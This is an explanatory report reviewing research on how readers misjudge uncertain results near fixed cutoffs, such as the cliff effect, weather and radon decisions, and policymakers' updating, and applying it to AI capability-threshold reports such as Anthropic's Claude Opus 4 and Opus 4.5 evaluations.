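The drops were much smaller than in the first experiment, and Helske and colleagues saw no clear sign of a cliff except perhaps with the classic interval. A few people had very large drops with the stepped violin, whose blocks of colour bring back a visible edge at 95%. Participants still liked this format best, and seven of them commented that the distinct steps were helpful, although the steps that make the display easy to read may also produce a cliff.

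Helske and colleagues suggest that the cliff effect may be more common when people compare an estimate with a fixed value, such as zero, than when they compare two estimates. This would matter for capability tests, where readers usually compare a model's score with a fixed cutoff. The evidence is thin because it comes from comparing two separate groups of volunteers, one of them very small, who answered different questions about different charts. Helske and colleagues say the result could be an artefact of their setup or the small sample.

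The second task was also harder. Average confidence at p = 0.04 was about 50 points, compared with 70 in the first experiment, and more people gave answers that rose with p. Participants who can't read a chart well won't show a cliff at 0.05, but that doesn't mean they are weighing the evidence carefully.

The geometry of the intervals is another possible explanation. A single interval just touches zero at p = 0.05, but two groups' intervals, if similar in length, just touch at a p-value of about 0.006. At p = 0.05 they still overlap by nearly a third of their length. Someone who wrongly believes that any overlap makes a difference non-significant would therefore see no change between 0.04 and 0.06. Their cliff would be somewhere between 0.001 and 0.01, where this experiment's measure couldn't detect it.

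Researchers do make this mistake. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) cites a study in which psychologists, neuroscientists and medical researchers tried to position two error bars so that the difference would be just significant. Most misunderstood how overlap relates to significance. Helske and colleagues' data are consistent with a cliff in the wrong place. Below 0.05, confidence fell most slowly with the classic interval in the first experiment and fastest with it in the second. But the model fitted a single slope to that whole range, so it can't show whether the fall was gradual or sudden. A better test of the fixed-value idea would randomly assign people to see the same data as either two separate intervals or one interval for the difference between the groups.

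### Does a softer picture improve understanding?

A good display should do more than reduce the cliff, and other experiments have measured other goals. Correll and Gleicher, who were interested in the general public, tested four charts online: bars with error bars, a modified box plot, gradient plots and violins. They concluded that bar charts with error bars don't convey uncertainty accurately or consistently, and that people's judgements matched statistical reasoning better with gradients and violins. A year earlier, in a conference poster with the same title, Correll and Gleicher (2013) had reported that viewers misread error bars even on the most basic point, that a larger margin of error should make people less confident.

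One problem with error bars is that they have no fixed meaning. Correll and Gleicher looked through 163 papers from a visualization conference between 2010 and 2013 and found 46 that displayed averages. Of these, 36 used error bars, and 22 left them unlabelled. The labelled bars showed anything from the standard error to the full range of the data. A reader who doesn't know what the bars show can't tell how strong the evidence is, even if they are drawn as gradients.

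Other results are less favourable to violins. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, compared them with error bars and with animations that show possible outcomes one by one. People were about equally accurate with all three on most questions about a single quantity, but much more accurate with the animations on questions about two or three quantities. Helske and colleagues' first experiment involved a single quantity, so the violin may have changed how people expressed their confidence without helping them read the numbers more accurately. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, tested several displays with and without a mark for the average, and found that even this small addition slightly biased both estimates and decisions.

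A more serious problem is showing the wrong kind of uncertainty for the question. An average can be known very precisely even when individual outcomes vary a lot. Hofman and colleagues tested what happens when people see an interval for the average but care about an individual outcome.

The participants, recruited online, imagined competing to slide a boulder further across ice than an equally skilled opponent, for a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars". They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. The standard deviation of individual slides was 15.3 metres, so someone with the special boulder would win only 57% of the time. Renting it therefore raised their expected winnings by 17.5 Ice Dollars, or 7% of the prize.

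One group saw 95% confidence intervals for the two averages, based on 1,000 slides of each boulder. These ran about one metre either side of each average and did not overlap. The other group saw the same data with 95% prediction intervals, which cover 95% of individual slides. These ran 30 metres either side and overlapped almost completely. The results below are from the 1,743 participants who passed an attention check, for charts whose captions described only the interval shown.

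| | Confidence interval for the average | Prediction interval for single slides | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of winning | 86% | 67% | 57% |
| Willing to pay (Ice Dollars) | 80 | 50 | 17.5 |

Both groups were too optimistic, but people who saw confidence intervals were far more so. Adding information about both kinds of interval to the caption helped only partly, as people who saw the confidence intervals were then willing to pay 72 Ice Dollars and those who saw the prediction intervals 54. The correct price is calculated for people who only want to maximise their average winnings. Some of the overpayment might therefore reflect a taste for winning, but this can't explain why the two groups differed.

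A second experiment tried two other displays. One showed confidence intervals on an axis stretched to cover the full range of individual slides, which made the difference between the averages look small. The other animated individual slides. With the same small difference between boulders, people would pay 88 Ice Dollars after seeing ordinary confidence intervals, 70 with the stretched axis, 52 with prediction intervals and 49 with the animation. Stretching the axis is easy, and it removed about half of the gap in payments between confidence intervals and prediction intervals.

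Hofman and colleagues also tested a much better boulder, which would win 76% of the time, 19 percentage points more than the first special boulder. People's average estimate rose by 10 points when they saw prediction intervals or the animation, but by only 3 when they saw confidence intervals. Many people who saw confidence intervals were already close to certain of winning with the weaker boulder, so their estimates had little room to rise.

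Even experts can confuse how precisely an average is known with how much individual outcomes vary, as Zhang, Heck and colleagues found in three experiments reported in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*.

The gradient and violin plots in Helske and colleagues' experiments have the same problem, because they also show only the uncertainty in an average. Faded ends might stop a reader from overreacting when an interval crosses zero, but the reader could still have a badly exaggerated idea of what will happen in a particular case. Similarly, even a very precise average test score for an AI model doesn't show how reliably the model would do any one task.

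Readers may also resist the display changes meant to help them. Pierre Dragicevic, a visualization researcher, long urged colleagues to replace p-values with intervals. In a 2024 update to the web page *Bad Stats* (Dragicevic, 2014), he accepts that people find it hard not to read intervals as yes-or-no answers too, and thinks that showing continuous distributions may partly help. But he also expects journals to reject many papers that show only distributions, because readers want yes-or-no answers and often don't know what to do with uncertain ones.

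## Decisions against a fixed limit: freezing roads and household radon

Some readers have to make a yes-or-no decision. A road manager must decide whether to salt the roads tonight, and a homeowner must decide whether to pay to remove radon, a radioactive gas that can cause lung cancer. Each compares a forecast or measurement with a fixed limit (32°F for ice, an official concentration for radon), and the two may be close. This is more like judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold than like interpreting a p-value. However, most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public making hypothetical decisions, sometimes with a little real money at stake.

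One way to help such readers is to report an **exceedance probability**, which is the probability, given the data and a statistical model, that the true value is above a stated limit. If the 45 software problems that Claude Opus 4.5 attempted were a random sample, and every pass rate seemed equally likely beforehand, solving 21 of them would give a 33% chance that the model's true pass rate was above the 50% cutoff. Solving 22 would raise this to 44%, and solving 23 to 56%. The score crosses the cutoff between 22 and 23, but the probability rises by about the same amount between 21 and 22.

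### Whether to salt the roads

Weather forecasters can calculate the same kind of probability for temperatures at or below freezing. In 2012, the psychologists Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc published experiments on whether seeing this probability improves people's decisions. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes them in detail. Students played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 nights, they saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000. Not salting cost nothing if the temperature stayed above 32°F and $6,000 if it didn't, so salting was cheaper in the long run whenever the chance of freezing was above one in six, or about 17%. Students who did better than they would have by salting every night received a few dollars in real money.

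The forecasts ranged from 32°F to 37°F, so nearly all were on the safe side of the limit. Some students saw only the temperature. Others also saw the chance of freezing, either as a probability ("20% chance") or as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"). A fourth group saw the temperature and a computer's advice to salt or not, which always followed the 17% rule.

The forecasts were off by an average of 3.3°F on half of the nights and 6.5°F on the other half. LeClerc's main results come from 150 students who saw the more accurate forecasts first. The table shows how much more their choices cost per night, on average, than the best possible choices. This is calculated from the chance of freezing, so luck doesn't affect it. The table also shows their errors on nights when that chance was close to 17%, and their trust in the forecasts on a scale from 1 to 5.

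| What students saw | Loss, accurate forecasts | Loss, inaccurate forecasts | Salted needlessly (10–16% chance) | Failed to salt (17–23% chance) | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 30% | 51% | 2.1 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 | 22% | 51% | 2.2 |
| Temperature and probability | $91 | $355 | 10% | 65% | 2.6 |
| Temperature and frequency | $89 | $320 | 21% | 54% | 2.8 |

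Students who saw the chance of freezing, in either form, lost about a third less than those who saw only the temperature, and trusted the forecasts more. Roulston and colleagues, who devised an earlier version of the game in 2006, also found that people made better decisions when given information about uncertainty.

Students in every group made worse choices when forecast errors were larger. Losses grew by fewer dollars among students who knew the chance of freezing, but in every group they were three and a half to four times as large as with the more accurate forecasts. Clearer evidence comes from 22 nights on which salting was right at both levels of accuracy. When the forecasts became less accurate, students who knew the chance of freezing salted more often (72% of the time, up from 64%), while the others salted less often (58%, down from 63%). The forecast temperatures were the same,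 but a less accurate forecast of 35°F leaves a greater chance of ice. Students who were given the chance of freezing could see it rise, while the others could see only that the forecasts kept being wrong.

Trust fell in every group as the errors grew, and knowing the chance of freezing did not clearly reduce the fall. The benefits also depended on which forecasts came first. Among the 134 students who began with the less accurate ones, the forecast format made no significant difference to losses or trust, even after the forecasts improved. Bad early experience may have led them to ignore the extra information.

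### When 20% sounds like a small chance

The probability did not help on nights when the chance of freezing was just high enough to justify salting. When the chance was 17–23%, students who saw it failed to salt 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only the temperature. They apparently thought such a chance was too small to worry about. Those who reported a cutoff for salting put it at 31% on average. Of the 155 students who saw a probability or frequency, only two mentioned weighing the cost of salt against the penalty. LeClerc notes that an earlier experiment by Nadav-Greenberg and Joslyn found the same weakness at low probabilities.

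Salting every night, regardless of the forecast, would have lost $76 a night with the accurate forecasts and nothing with the inaccurate ones, which is less than any group in the table lost. It would also have lost less, on average, than every group in the two follow-up experiments. This result depends on the prices, since salting every night would be wasteful if salt cost much more, but it shows that the students were far from using the probability well.

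Students who followed the computer's advice every night would have made no errors by the 17% rule. Most didn't follow it every night, and the group that received advice did no better overall than the group that saw only the temperature. In the second experiment, LeClerc explained the calculation behind the advice to some students and its long-run benefit to others. Neither explanation significantly reduced losses or increased trust, although students with advice made somewhat fewer errors near 17%.

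The third experiment combined advice with the chance of freezing. Students' choices cost $1,034 a night when the chance was given as a probability and $1,054 when it was given as a frequency, compared with $1,121 when they saw only the temperature. Students who got the advice and the chance of freezing still failed to salt on about as many of the nights with a 17–23% chance as students who saw only the temperature. The experiment had no group that saw the probability without advice, so it can't show how much the advice added.

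Exceedance probabilities therefore seem to help people choose, but mostly when the right choice is clear. Readers of a capability report might treat a 33% chance that a model is above a cutoff as "probably not" and think no further about it. Whether 33% is enough to justify a safeguard depends on the safeguard's drawbacks and the harm it might prevent. If a report gave the probability without saying how high it must be for the developer to act, readers would have to invent their own cutoff, as the students did.

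### Mistaking a range for something else

A forecast can also express uncertainty as a range of likely temperatures. In three experiments, Savelli and Joslyn (2013, *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users*) found that ranges helped people estimate temperatures more than single-number forecasts did. But when the forecast included a picture of the range, some people thought it showed how the temperature would change between day and night. Almost nobody made this mistake when the range appeared only in words, and the pictures had no compensating advantage.

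Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, call this a deterministic construal error, in which people mistake a picture of uncertainty for a picture of something definite. Similarly, someone looking at an interval around a model's test score could think its ends were the model's worst and best attempts. The softer edges of a gradient or violin plot would not correct that misunderstanding.

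### When to leave for the bus

Pictures did better in an experiment on bus arrival times. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) had 408 people use a simulated phone app to make up to 40 decisions each about when to go to a bus stop. In one version, people earned coins for every minute they spent watching television at home or having brunch with friends, and lost coins for every minute at the stop. The coins determined a small cash bonus.

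Each person used one of ten displays. The simplest gave only the most likely arrival time. Three added a sentence giving a 60%, 85% or 99% chance that the bus would come at a certain time or later. The rest were pictures, including intervals, smooth curves and **quantile dotplots**, which show the possible arrival times as equally likely dots on a timeline. With 50 dots, each stands for a 2% chance. If four dots lie before the eight-minute mark, someone who reaches the stop in eight minutes has an 8% chance of having missed the bus.

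People made the best choices with the 50-dot plot. By the end of the experiment, their choices were worth 97% of the best possible average payoff, five percentage points more than those of people who saw only the most likely time (95% interval, 2 to 8 points). Their choices also varied less in quality. People did nearly as well with a cumulative plot, which shows the chance of still catching the bus at each possible arrival time. They did less well with ordinary intervals and with smooth probability curves, which closely resemble the violin plot. Dots may be easier to use because people can count them instead of judging an area.

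The 99% sentence was about as good on average as a 20-dot plot, while the 85% sentence was little better than showing no uncertainty. Fernandes and colleagues had included three versions because the most useful probability depends on the person and the situation. Someone with an important appointment needs to know about small chances of missing the bus, but someone meeting a relaxed friend may not. This is less of a problem when everyone is concerned with the same limit, as with freezing roads. A developer could likewise report the probability that a model is above its published cutoff, but readers who thought the cutoff was in the wrong place would need to see the whole distribution.

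People in both the bus and road experiments learned the outcome of each choice they made. With the best bus displays, the quality of choices rose by about five points over the experiment, while people without uncertainty information barely improved, so much of the displays' advantage may have come from practice. A reader of capability reports sees only a few results a year and may never find out whether a judgement about one of them was right.

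### Does perceived danger jump at an official limit?

Studies of radon and asbestos come closer to testing how people judge danger on either side of an official limit, which the road and bus experiments did not test. In 1992, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) advised people to fix their homes if the radon level was 4 picocuries per litre of air or more, and to consider doing so if it was between 2 and 4. Researchers working with the agency tested leaflets that explained such levels to homeowners, and *How Location and an Action Standard on a Risk Ladder Affect Perceived Risk* (Baker, 1995) summarises their results.

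The first study, in 1989, compared seven leaflets about radon or asbestos. Four included an official action level, above which they recommended reducing the contamination. The intentions of people who read those four were more likely to match the recommendation, and those whose imagined test result was below the action level saw less risk than those whose result was above it. This difference in perceived risk doesn't establish a jump at the action level, because lower results also meant less contamination and therefore less danger. Each action level also came with a recommendation, so the study can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the advice.

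A 1991 follow-up set an action level for asbestos at 3 fibres per litre and gave people one of four results (0.8, 2.5, 3.5 or 24). The middle two are a good test for a jump at the limit because they are close together but on opposite sides of it. Some people saw only the action level, while others also saw a risk ladder, a vertical scale with low exposures at the bottom and high ones at the top. According to Baker, the effect on perceived threat was slightly stronger without the ladder. But Baker's summary doesn't compare the 2.5 and 3.5 groups directly, so we can't tell from it whether the ladder reduced a jump at the limit or made people less worried in general.

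A result's position on the ladder can affect how threatening it seems. Sandman, Weinstein and Miller (1994), in *High Risk or Low*, asked New Jersey homeowners to imagine a certain level of radon or asbestos in their homes. In two experiments, people felt more threatened when the same level appeared three-quarters of the way up the ladder instead of one-quarter. Their plans to act changed significantly in only one of the experiments. Anyone who charts capability scores must similarly choose where the axis ends. A score of 47% is near the middle of an axis that runs from 0 to 100% and near the top of one that ends at 50%.

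Baker combined the two ideas in an experiment with 78 Air Force employees, who read about an invented hazard called fibronite. Each person's result was either a quarter or three-quarters of the way up the ladder. Some ladders had no action level, and others had one just above or just below the person's result. This is a good way to look for a jump, because the action level moves while the danger stays the same. The table gives the average perceived threat on a scale from 4 to 23.

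| Action level on the ladder | Result a quarter of the way up | Result three-quarters of the way up | Both positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 16.3 | 15.8 |
| Just above the person's result | 11.8 | 13.7 | 12.8 |
| Just below the person's result | 11.5 | 16.1 | 13.8 |

Being over the limit instead of under it raised perceived threat by an average of one point, which was not statistically significant. Moving the result up the ladder raised perceived threat by 2.5 points. The limit appeared to matter more when the result was already high on the ladder, but with 13 people in each cell this could be chance. Baker's figures give a 95% interval of roughly −0.9 to 2.9 points for the average effect of crossing the limit, so that effect could be as large as the effect of position.

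A difference between the two sides wouldn't necessarily be a mistake, either. Readers can learn something from an official limit about how much contamination experts consider acceptable, so those whose result is below it have some reason to worry less.

### Readers who don't trust the limit

A drinking-water study found no sign of a jump in concern at the official standard. Johnson and Chess (2003), in *How Reassuring are Risk Comparisons to Pollution Standards and Emission Limits?*, surveyed people living within a mile of industrial sites in New Jersey. Each participant read one of three descriptions of an industrial chemical in their water supply. The level before treatment was either just above or just below the standard, and the level after treatment was either just below the standard or half of it (Johnson 2003, *Public Reactions to Risk Comparisons*). People were very concerned in all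 three cases, and the differences were not significant.

However, the water people would drink always met the standard, so the experiment never tested how people react when tap water exceeds it. More surprisingly, even water at half the permitted level caused great concern. If people are already worried well below a limit, their worry has less room to rise at the limit.

These studies therefore don't show that an official limit creates a sharp jump in perceived danger, and they can't show whether a display would remove one. They do suggest that a limit affects people differently. Johnson and Chess estimate that perhaps half of those living near industry are reassured when pollution is below an official benchmark. About half doubted that the government would set the limits properly, and many thought the limits reflected economic interests as well as health. Johnson and Chess think trust explains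 the disagreement about benchmarks better than knowledge does, but that both explanations need more testing.

This could matter for capability thresholds because the companies that set them also sell the models. Readers who trust a company may be reassured by a score just below its cutoff, while those who don't may dismiss the cutoff. The second group would then show no cliff effect, however the company displayed the result.

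## How policy officials read study results

Government officials read evidence as part of their job, unlike most participants in the road, bus and radon experiments. Economists have used results from social programmes, such as school meals, to test whether officials notice uncertainty at all, which studies of the cliff effect usually don't test.

### Wide and narrow intervals

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, questioned 400 people, most of them at workshops or offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers in government agencies. Two fifths were policy practitioners, mainly staff of the banks and of aid agencies, and the rest were researchers.

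Participants imagined a programme meant to raise school enrolment from 90%. They assigned probabilities to its possible effects, from a 5-point fall to a 10-point rise, then saw bar charts of two hypothetical studies and assigned probabilities again. The charts randomly included a result two points better or worse than the participant had expected, and had narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none.

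How far someone should move depends on how uncertain they were and how precise the new result is. In Vivalt and Coville's model, the correct weight on the new result is

k = v₀² / (v₀² + v₁²)

where v₀ is the standard deviation of the reader's earlier belief and v₁ is the standard error of the new result. At k = 0 the reader doesn't move, and at k = 1 the reader adopts the new estimate outright. Suppose a reader expects an effect of 3 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and a study then finds 5. If its 95% interval runs 2 points either side, k is 0.68 and the reader should move to about 4.4. If the interval runs 5 points either side, k is 0.26 and the reader should move only to 3.5. Someone who moves to 4 in both cases is neglecting the width of the interval. Vivalt and Coville call this variance neglect.

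Vivalt and Coville found clearer evidence that participants favored good news than that they neglected uncertainty. The odds that participants moved more than halfway to a new result were about twice as high when it was better than they had expected. Among participants whose updated estimates fell between their original estimate and the new result, the pattern fitted neglect of uncertainty, but it was no longer statistically significant when Vivalt and Coville included slightly more extreme answers. The answers were also noisy. Only 55% fell between the original estimate and the new result, and the rest came from people who moved away from the new evidence or overshot it.

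Vivalt and Coville simulated how such biases could affect a typical reader of six studies. The simulated reader expected an effect of 4.5 points when the evidence supported 4.1, and had a 95% range 2.2 points wide when it should have been 3.2. Policymakers, practitioners and researchers had similar biases, but policymakers started with higher expectations and more certainty, even though they knew less about the programmes.

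### Do officials look for significance?

Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, asked policymakers and practitioners to choose between pairs of invented programmes. Each programme had a study estimating an effect of 0, 5 or 10 points on enrolment, with an interval of either 1 or 10 points on each side. The choices show how much estimated effect people would give up to get another feature. Vivalt (2025), in *The Evidence-to-Policy Pipeline*, gives results for 156 people. Practitioners would give up 5.1 points for the narrower interval. Policymakers would give up only 1.2, which could easily be chance. They would give up 5.0 for a local expert's recommendation and 5.8 for a study from their own country.

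There was also tentative evidence of a cliff effect. When Vivalt and colleagues accounted for whether each result was statistically significant, the preference for large effects and narrow intervals disappeared, so people may have been sorting studies into those that showed an effect and those that didn't. They call this test crude because they hadn't designed the experiment for it. For example, the interval around an estimate of 5 points ran either from 4 to 6 or from −5 to 15, so the two results differed greatly in strength of evidence as well as in significance.

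A much larger survey suggests that statistical significance matters little to officials. *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) surveyed 1,713 US local government employees, few of them elected, in November 2025. Each employee saw four tables, each comparing two invented programmes on 15 features, and said which programme, if either, they would recommend.

| Change in what the table said | Change in the chance of a recommendation |
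|---|---|
| No effect to large effect | +28 points |
| Unfavourable to favourable politics | +8.9 points |
| Not significant to significant | +4.2 points |
| 20 participants to 5,000 | +3.2 points |
| Focus group to randomised experiment | +2.2 points (not significant) |

A large effect even made officials think better of the study's methods, which Spohn and colleagues describe as a halo effect.

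The 4.2-point difference is small beside the shifts seen among journal editors, but significance was only one of 15 rows in the tables the officials saw. A cutoff is much harder to overlook when a capability report opens with whether a model passed it. Only 0.7% of the officials whom Spohn and colleagues emailed took part, and they may not be typical. Officials may also pay more attention to study quality when they have fewer other things to consider. Nakajima (2021), in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, found that US education officials did prefer larger studies when they were choosing between studies rather than programmes.

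### Two different mistakes about one score

Neglecting an interval's width means ignoring the uncertainty, which is a different mistake from the cliff effect, where a reader turns that uncertainty into a yes or no. Suppose a developer's cutoff is a pass rate of 50%, and a model solves about 47% of the problems in each of three tests that differ only in length. The chances in the third column again assume that every pass rate seemed equally likely before testing.

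| Problems in the test | 95% interval | Chance that the true rate is above 50% | Reader who ignores the width | Reader who checks whether the interval includes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 32% to 61% | 33% | Slightly below | Could be above |
| 1,000 | 43.9% to 50.1% | 3% | Slightly below | Could be above |
| 1,200 | 44.2% to 49.8% | 2% | Slightly below | Below |

The first reader misses the difference between a 33% chance and a 3% chance, so might accept the 45-problem test as good evidence that the model is below the cutoff. The second reader doubts the 45-problem result, but doubts the 1,000-problem result just as much and the 1,200-problem result not at all, although the chance falls by only one percentage point between the last two. Someone who notices only that 47% is less than 50% makes both mistakes, ignoring the interval and still reaching a yes-or-no verdict.

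The two mistakes probably need different remedies. A gradient plot may help the second reader by blurring the end of the interval, but it may not help the first, who looks only at the middle. The exceedance probability in the third column might help the first reader more, because it already reflects the interval's width.

It can be hard to tell from people's choices which mistake they are making. In another part of Vivalt and Coville's experiment, 308 participants divided a small sum between cash payments to families, school meals and further research, knowing that one person's choice would be carried out with real money. They saw two real results for the cash payments, with intervals of either 2 or 5 points on each side. Those who saw the wide intervals gave the payments a share 8.4 percentage points smaller and research a share 5.7 points larger, so people didn't ignore the intervals completely.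 They may have been responding sensibly to uncertainty, or only checking whether the intervals reached zero. Either would have reduced the payments' share, because all of the wide intervals reached zero and at least one in each pair of narrow ones did not.

### Presentations that helped

Vivalt and Coville also looked for easier ways to convey precision. In a follow-up, online workers said how many tokens they would pay to see a study before guessing a programme's effect. Some offers expressed the study's precision as a confidence interval, and others as the equivalent sample size.

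| Description of the study | Payment for the most precise study | Payment for the least precise study |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval | 22 tokens | 17 tokens |
| Sample size | 26 tokens | 15 tokens |
| What it was worth, given their beliefs | 40 tokens | 5 tokens |

Sample sizes helped people distinguish precise studies from imprecise ones, but not nearly enough. The workers also paid more for a 99% interval than for a 95% interval from the same study, even though both contain the same information. Many of them probably didn't understand what the percentage meant.

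A capability report could state the number of problems as well as the interval. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers for a measure of uncertainty and, for full credit, the number of runs. If a report gave the number of runs without the number of problems, readers might mistake repeated runs for extra problems.

Other aids make it easier to judge how large an effect is. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, tested two such aids on 191 US federal employees, many of them senior, from 22 agencies. The employees read about six invented programmes and gave the highest cost at which they would fund each one. The descriptions varied in how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it achieved its final goal or only a step towards it. The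 strongest version of a programme had up to 1,000 times the impact of the weakest.

Toma and Bell measured sensitivity as an elasticity, roughly the percentage by which a person's valuation rises when impact rises by 1%. Without the aids, the employees' elasticity was 0.33, so they valued a programme with ten times the impact only about twice as much. An elasticity of 1 isn't necessarily correct, because an official may value a programme for reasons other than its impact, such as its political appeal. But the aids raised the elasticity substantially, which suggests the employees had found the comparison difficult.

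| Presentation | Federal employees | 500 members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Two versions of a programme side by side | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Annual cost per person helped | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Both aids together | Not tested | 0.60 |

When the employees saw two versions side by side, they valued one with ten times the impact about four times as much. They readily saw which version was better, but they distinguished less well among the three weaker versions. So the display that helped most also encouraged people to sort programmes into high and low. A report that puts a model's score next to a cutoff might do the same, making it obvious which number is larger but not how much the gap matters. The aids had no effect on later judgements made without them. None of the descriptions included an interval, so the experiment can't show whether either aid would help people take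 account of uncertainty.

Even the units used to report an effect can affect a decision. Spohn and colleagues found that officials were over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when the table gave the effect as a percentage change instead of in percentage points. For example, a fall in evictions from 6% to 4.5% can be reported as a drop of 25% or of 1.5 points. Similarly, a rise in a model's pass rate from 47% to 51% can be reported as a gain of 4 points or of about 9%.

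### Readers of AI evaluations

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how officials or developers' staff interpret AI evaluation results, either near a cutoff or with different displays of uncertainty. In the closest work, researchers asked people what they need from such results. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people between February and April 2026, including technical evaluators, AI engineers and people who work on policy. All the policy interviewees said that policy readers need clear takeaways because they have little time.

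Reuel and colleagues built a website that summarises evaluation results in plain language for policy officials. It warns them when different organisations' scores for the same model on the same test differ by more than 5%. This threshold is the same for every test, regardless of sampling error, so the website introduces a new cutoff. Reuel and colleagues plan to study the website's usability but haven't yet tested whether it changes what readers conclude.

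*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier set of 19 interviews with policy analysts, researchers and people who build products. The interviewees used ordinary AI benchmarks mainly to rule models out. A low score could stop a model from being deployed, but a high score didn't guarantee deployment. Policy and product users often found benchmarks inadequate for important decisions. It isn't clear whether the same caution applies to tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score is the reassuring result and a developer may be eager to accept it.

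Experiments on readers of AI reports are feasible. In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), AI developers and members of the public read about an AI system, such as a supermarket checkout that recognises faces, in either a short card or a longer report, then wrote an email supporting or opposing the system. However, the materials described the risks and benefits of using each system, and the experiment didn't test how people respond to a score near a capability cutoff.

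Without an experiment of that kind, nobody knows whether officials would react more strongly to a rise from 49% to 51% than to one from 47% to 49%, or whether they would take an interval into account. It is also unknown whether developers' staff, who know how the tests were run, would read the results more carefully. The studies of social programmes give some reason to expect officials to pay too little attention to uncertainty. But they don't establish that officials share the cliff effect found among researchers, so a display that reduces the effect in researchers may have no such effect to reduce in officials.

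## Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5: test scores close to the line

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added safeguards even though the model had scored just below a cutoff. When it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November, several scores were within a few per cent of their cutoffs, some above and some below, and Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the next capability thresholds. Nobody measured how readers interpreted either set of results, so these cases can't show whether there was a cliff effect, but they do show what readers would have to consider to judge a close result well.

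### Safeguards against a danger that Anthropic couldn't rule out

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025 all its models were under ASL-2, which meant training them to refuse dangerous requests and guarding them against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 adds classifiers (automated filters that check conversations and block help with weapons) and defences against more sophisticated thieves. ASL-3 is meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

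Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* states that the company had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic applied them anyway. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to show that a model was "sufficiently below" a threshold or, if it couldn't, to "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold.

Under this rule, the safeguards still start all at once, but they start when Anthropic can no longer argue convincingly that a model is below the threshold, which may be long before the model reaches it. Anthropic foresaw "a substantial period" in which it might be unable to show that its models were close to a threshold but also unable to rule out the risk. The policy also allowed a milder response when a model was just below the threshold, letting the Responsible Scaling Officer limit further training until the ASL-3 safeguards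 were ready.

Part of the evidence on Opus 4 came from a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources. The others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to the internet-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
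| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had judged that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were both below 2.8, so that cutoff alone would not have distinguished them. Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 but found Opus 4 "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

A rough calculation supports the distinction. If the ± figures are standard deviations among about nine people in each group, the 95% interval for the ratio is about 1.2 to 2.5 for Sonnet 4, which is entirely below 2.8, and about 1.8 to 3.6 for Opus 4, which includes 2.8. If the ± figures are instead margins of error for the averages, both intervals are wider, and the trial alone can't rule out a ratio of 2.8 for either model.

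Neither calculation shows how well a written plan predicts what someone could do in practice. Anthropic called such trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real attempts, which also require materials, persistence and practical skill. Everyone in the trial also made critical errors. After the release, Ho and Berg addressed the same problem in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* and asked how Anthropic had reached its conclusion.

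Caution was also practical because Anthropic had expected since its previous model that it might soon need ASL-3, and had prepared the safeguards in advance. It could later remove them if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

### Opus 4.5 and the next two thresholds

Anthropic was going to apply ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4.5 in any case, so it had to decide whether the model had reached either of the next two thresholds. One was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The other, which Anthropic added to its policy in March 2025, was the ability to substantially help the weapons programme of a state with moderate resources. The results below come from the *System Card* (2025) that Anthropic released with the model.

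| Test | Result | Cutoff | Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified | 21 solved (47%) | Above 50% | "just below the threshold for saturation" |
| Research tasks, second set | 0.604 | 0.6 | "narrowly surpassing our rule-out threshold" |
| Virology trial: ratio of scores with and without the model | 1.97 | Above 2 | "below the rule-out threshold" |
| Virology trial: average critical failures, out of 18 | 5.8 | Below 4.5 | No separate verdict |

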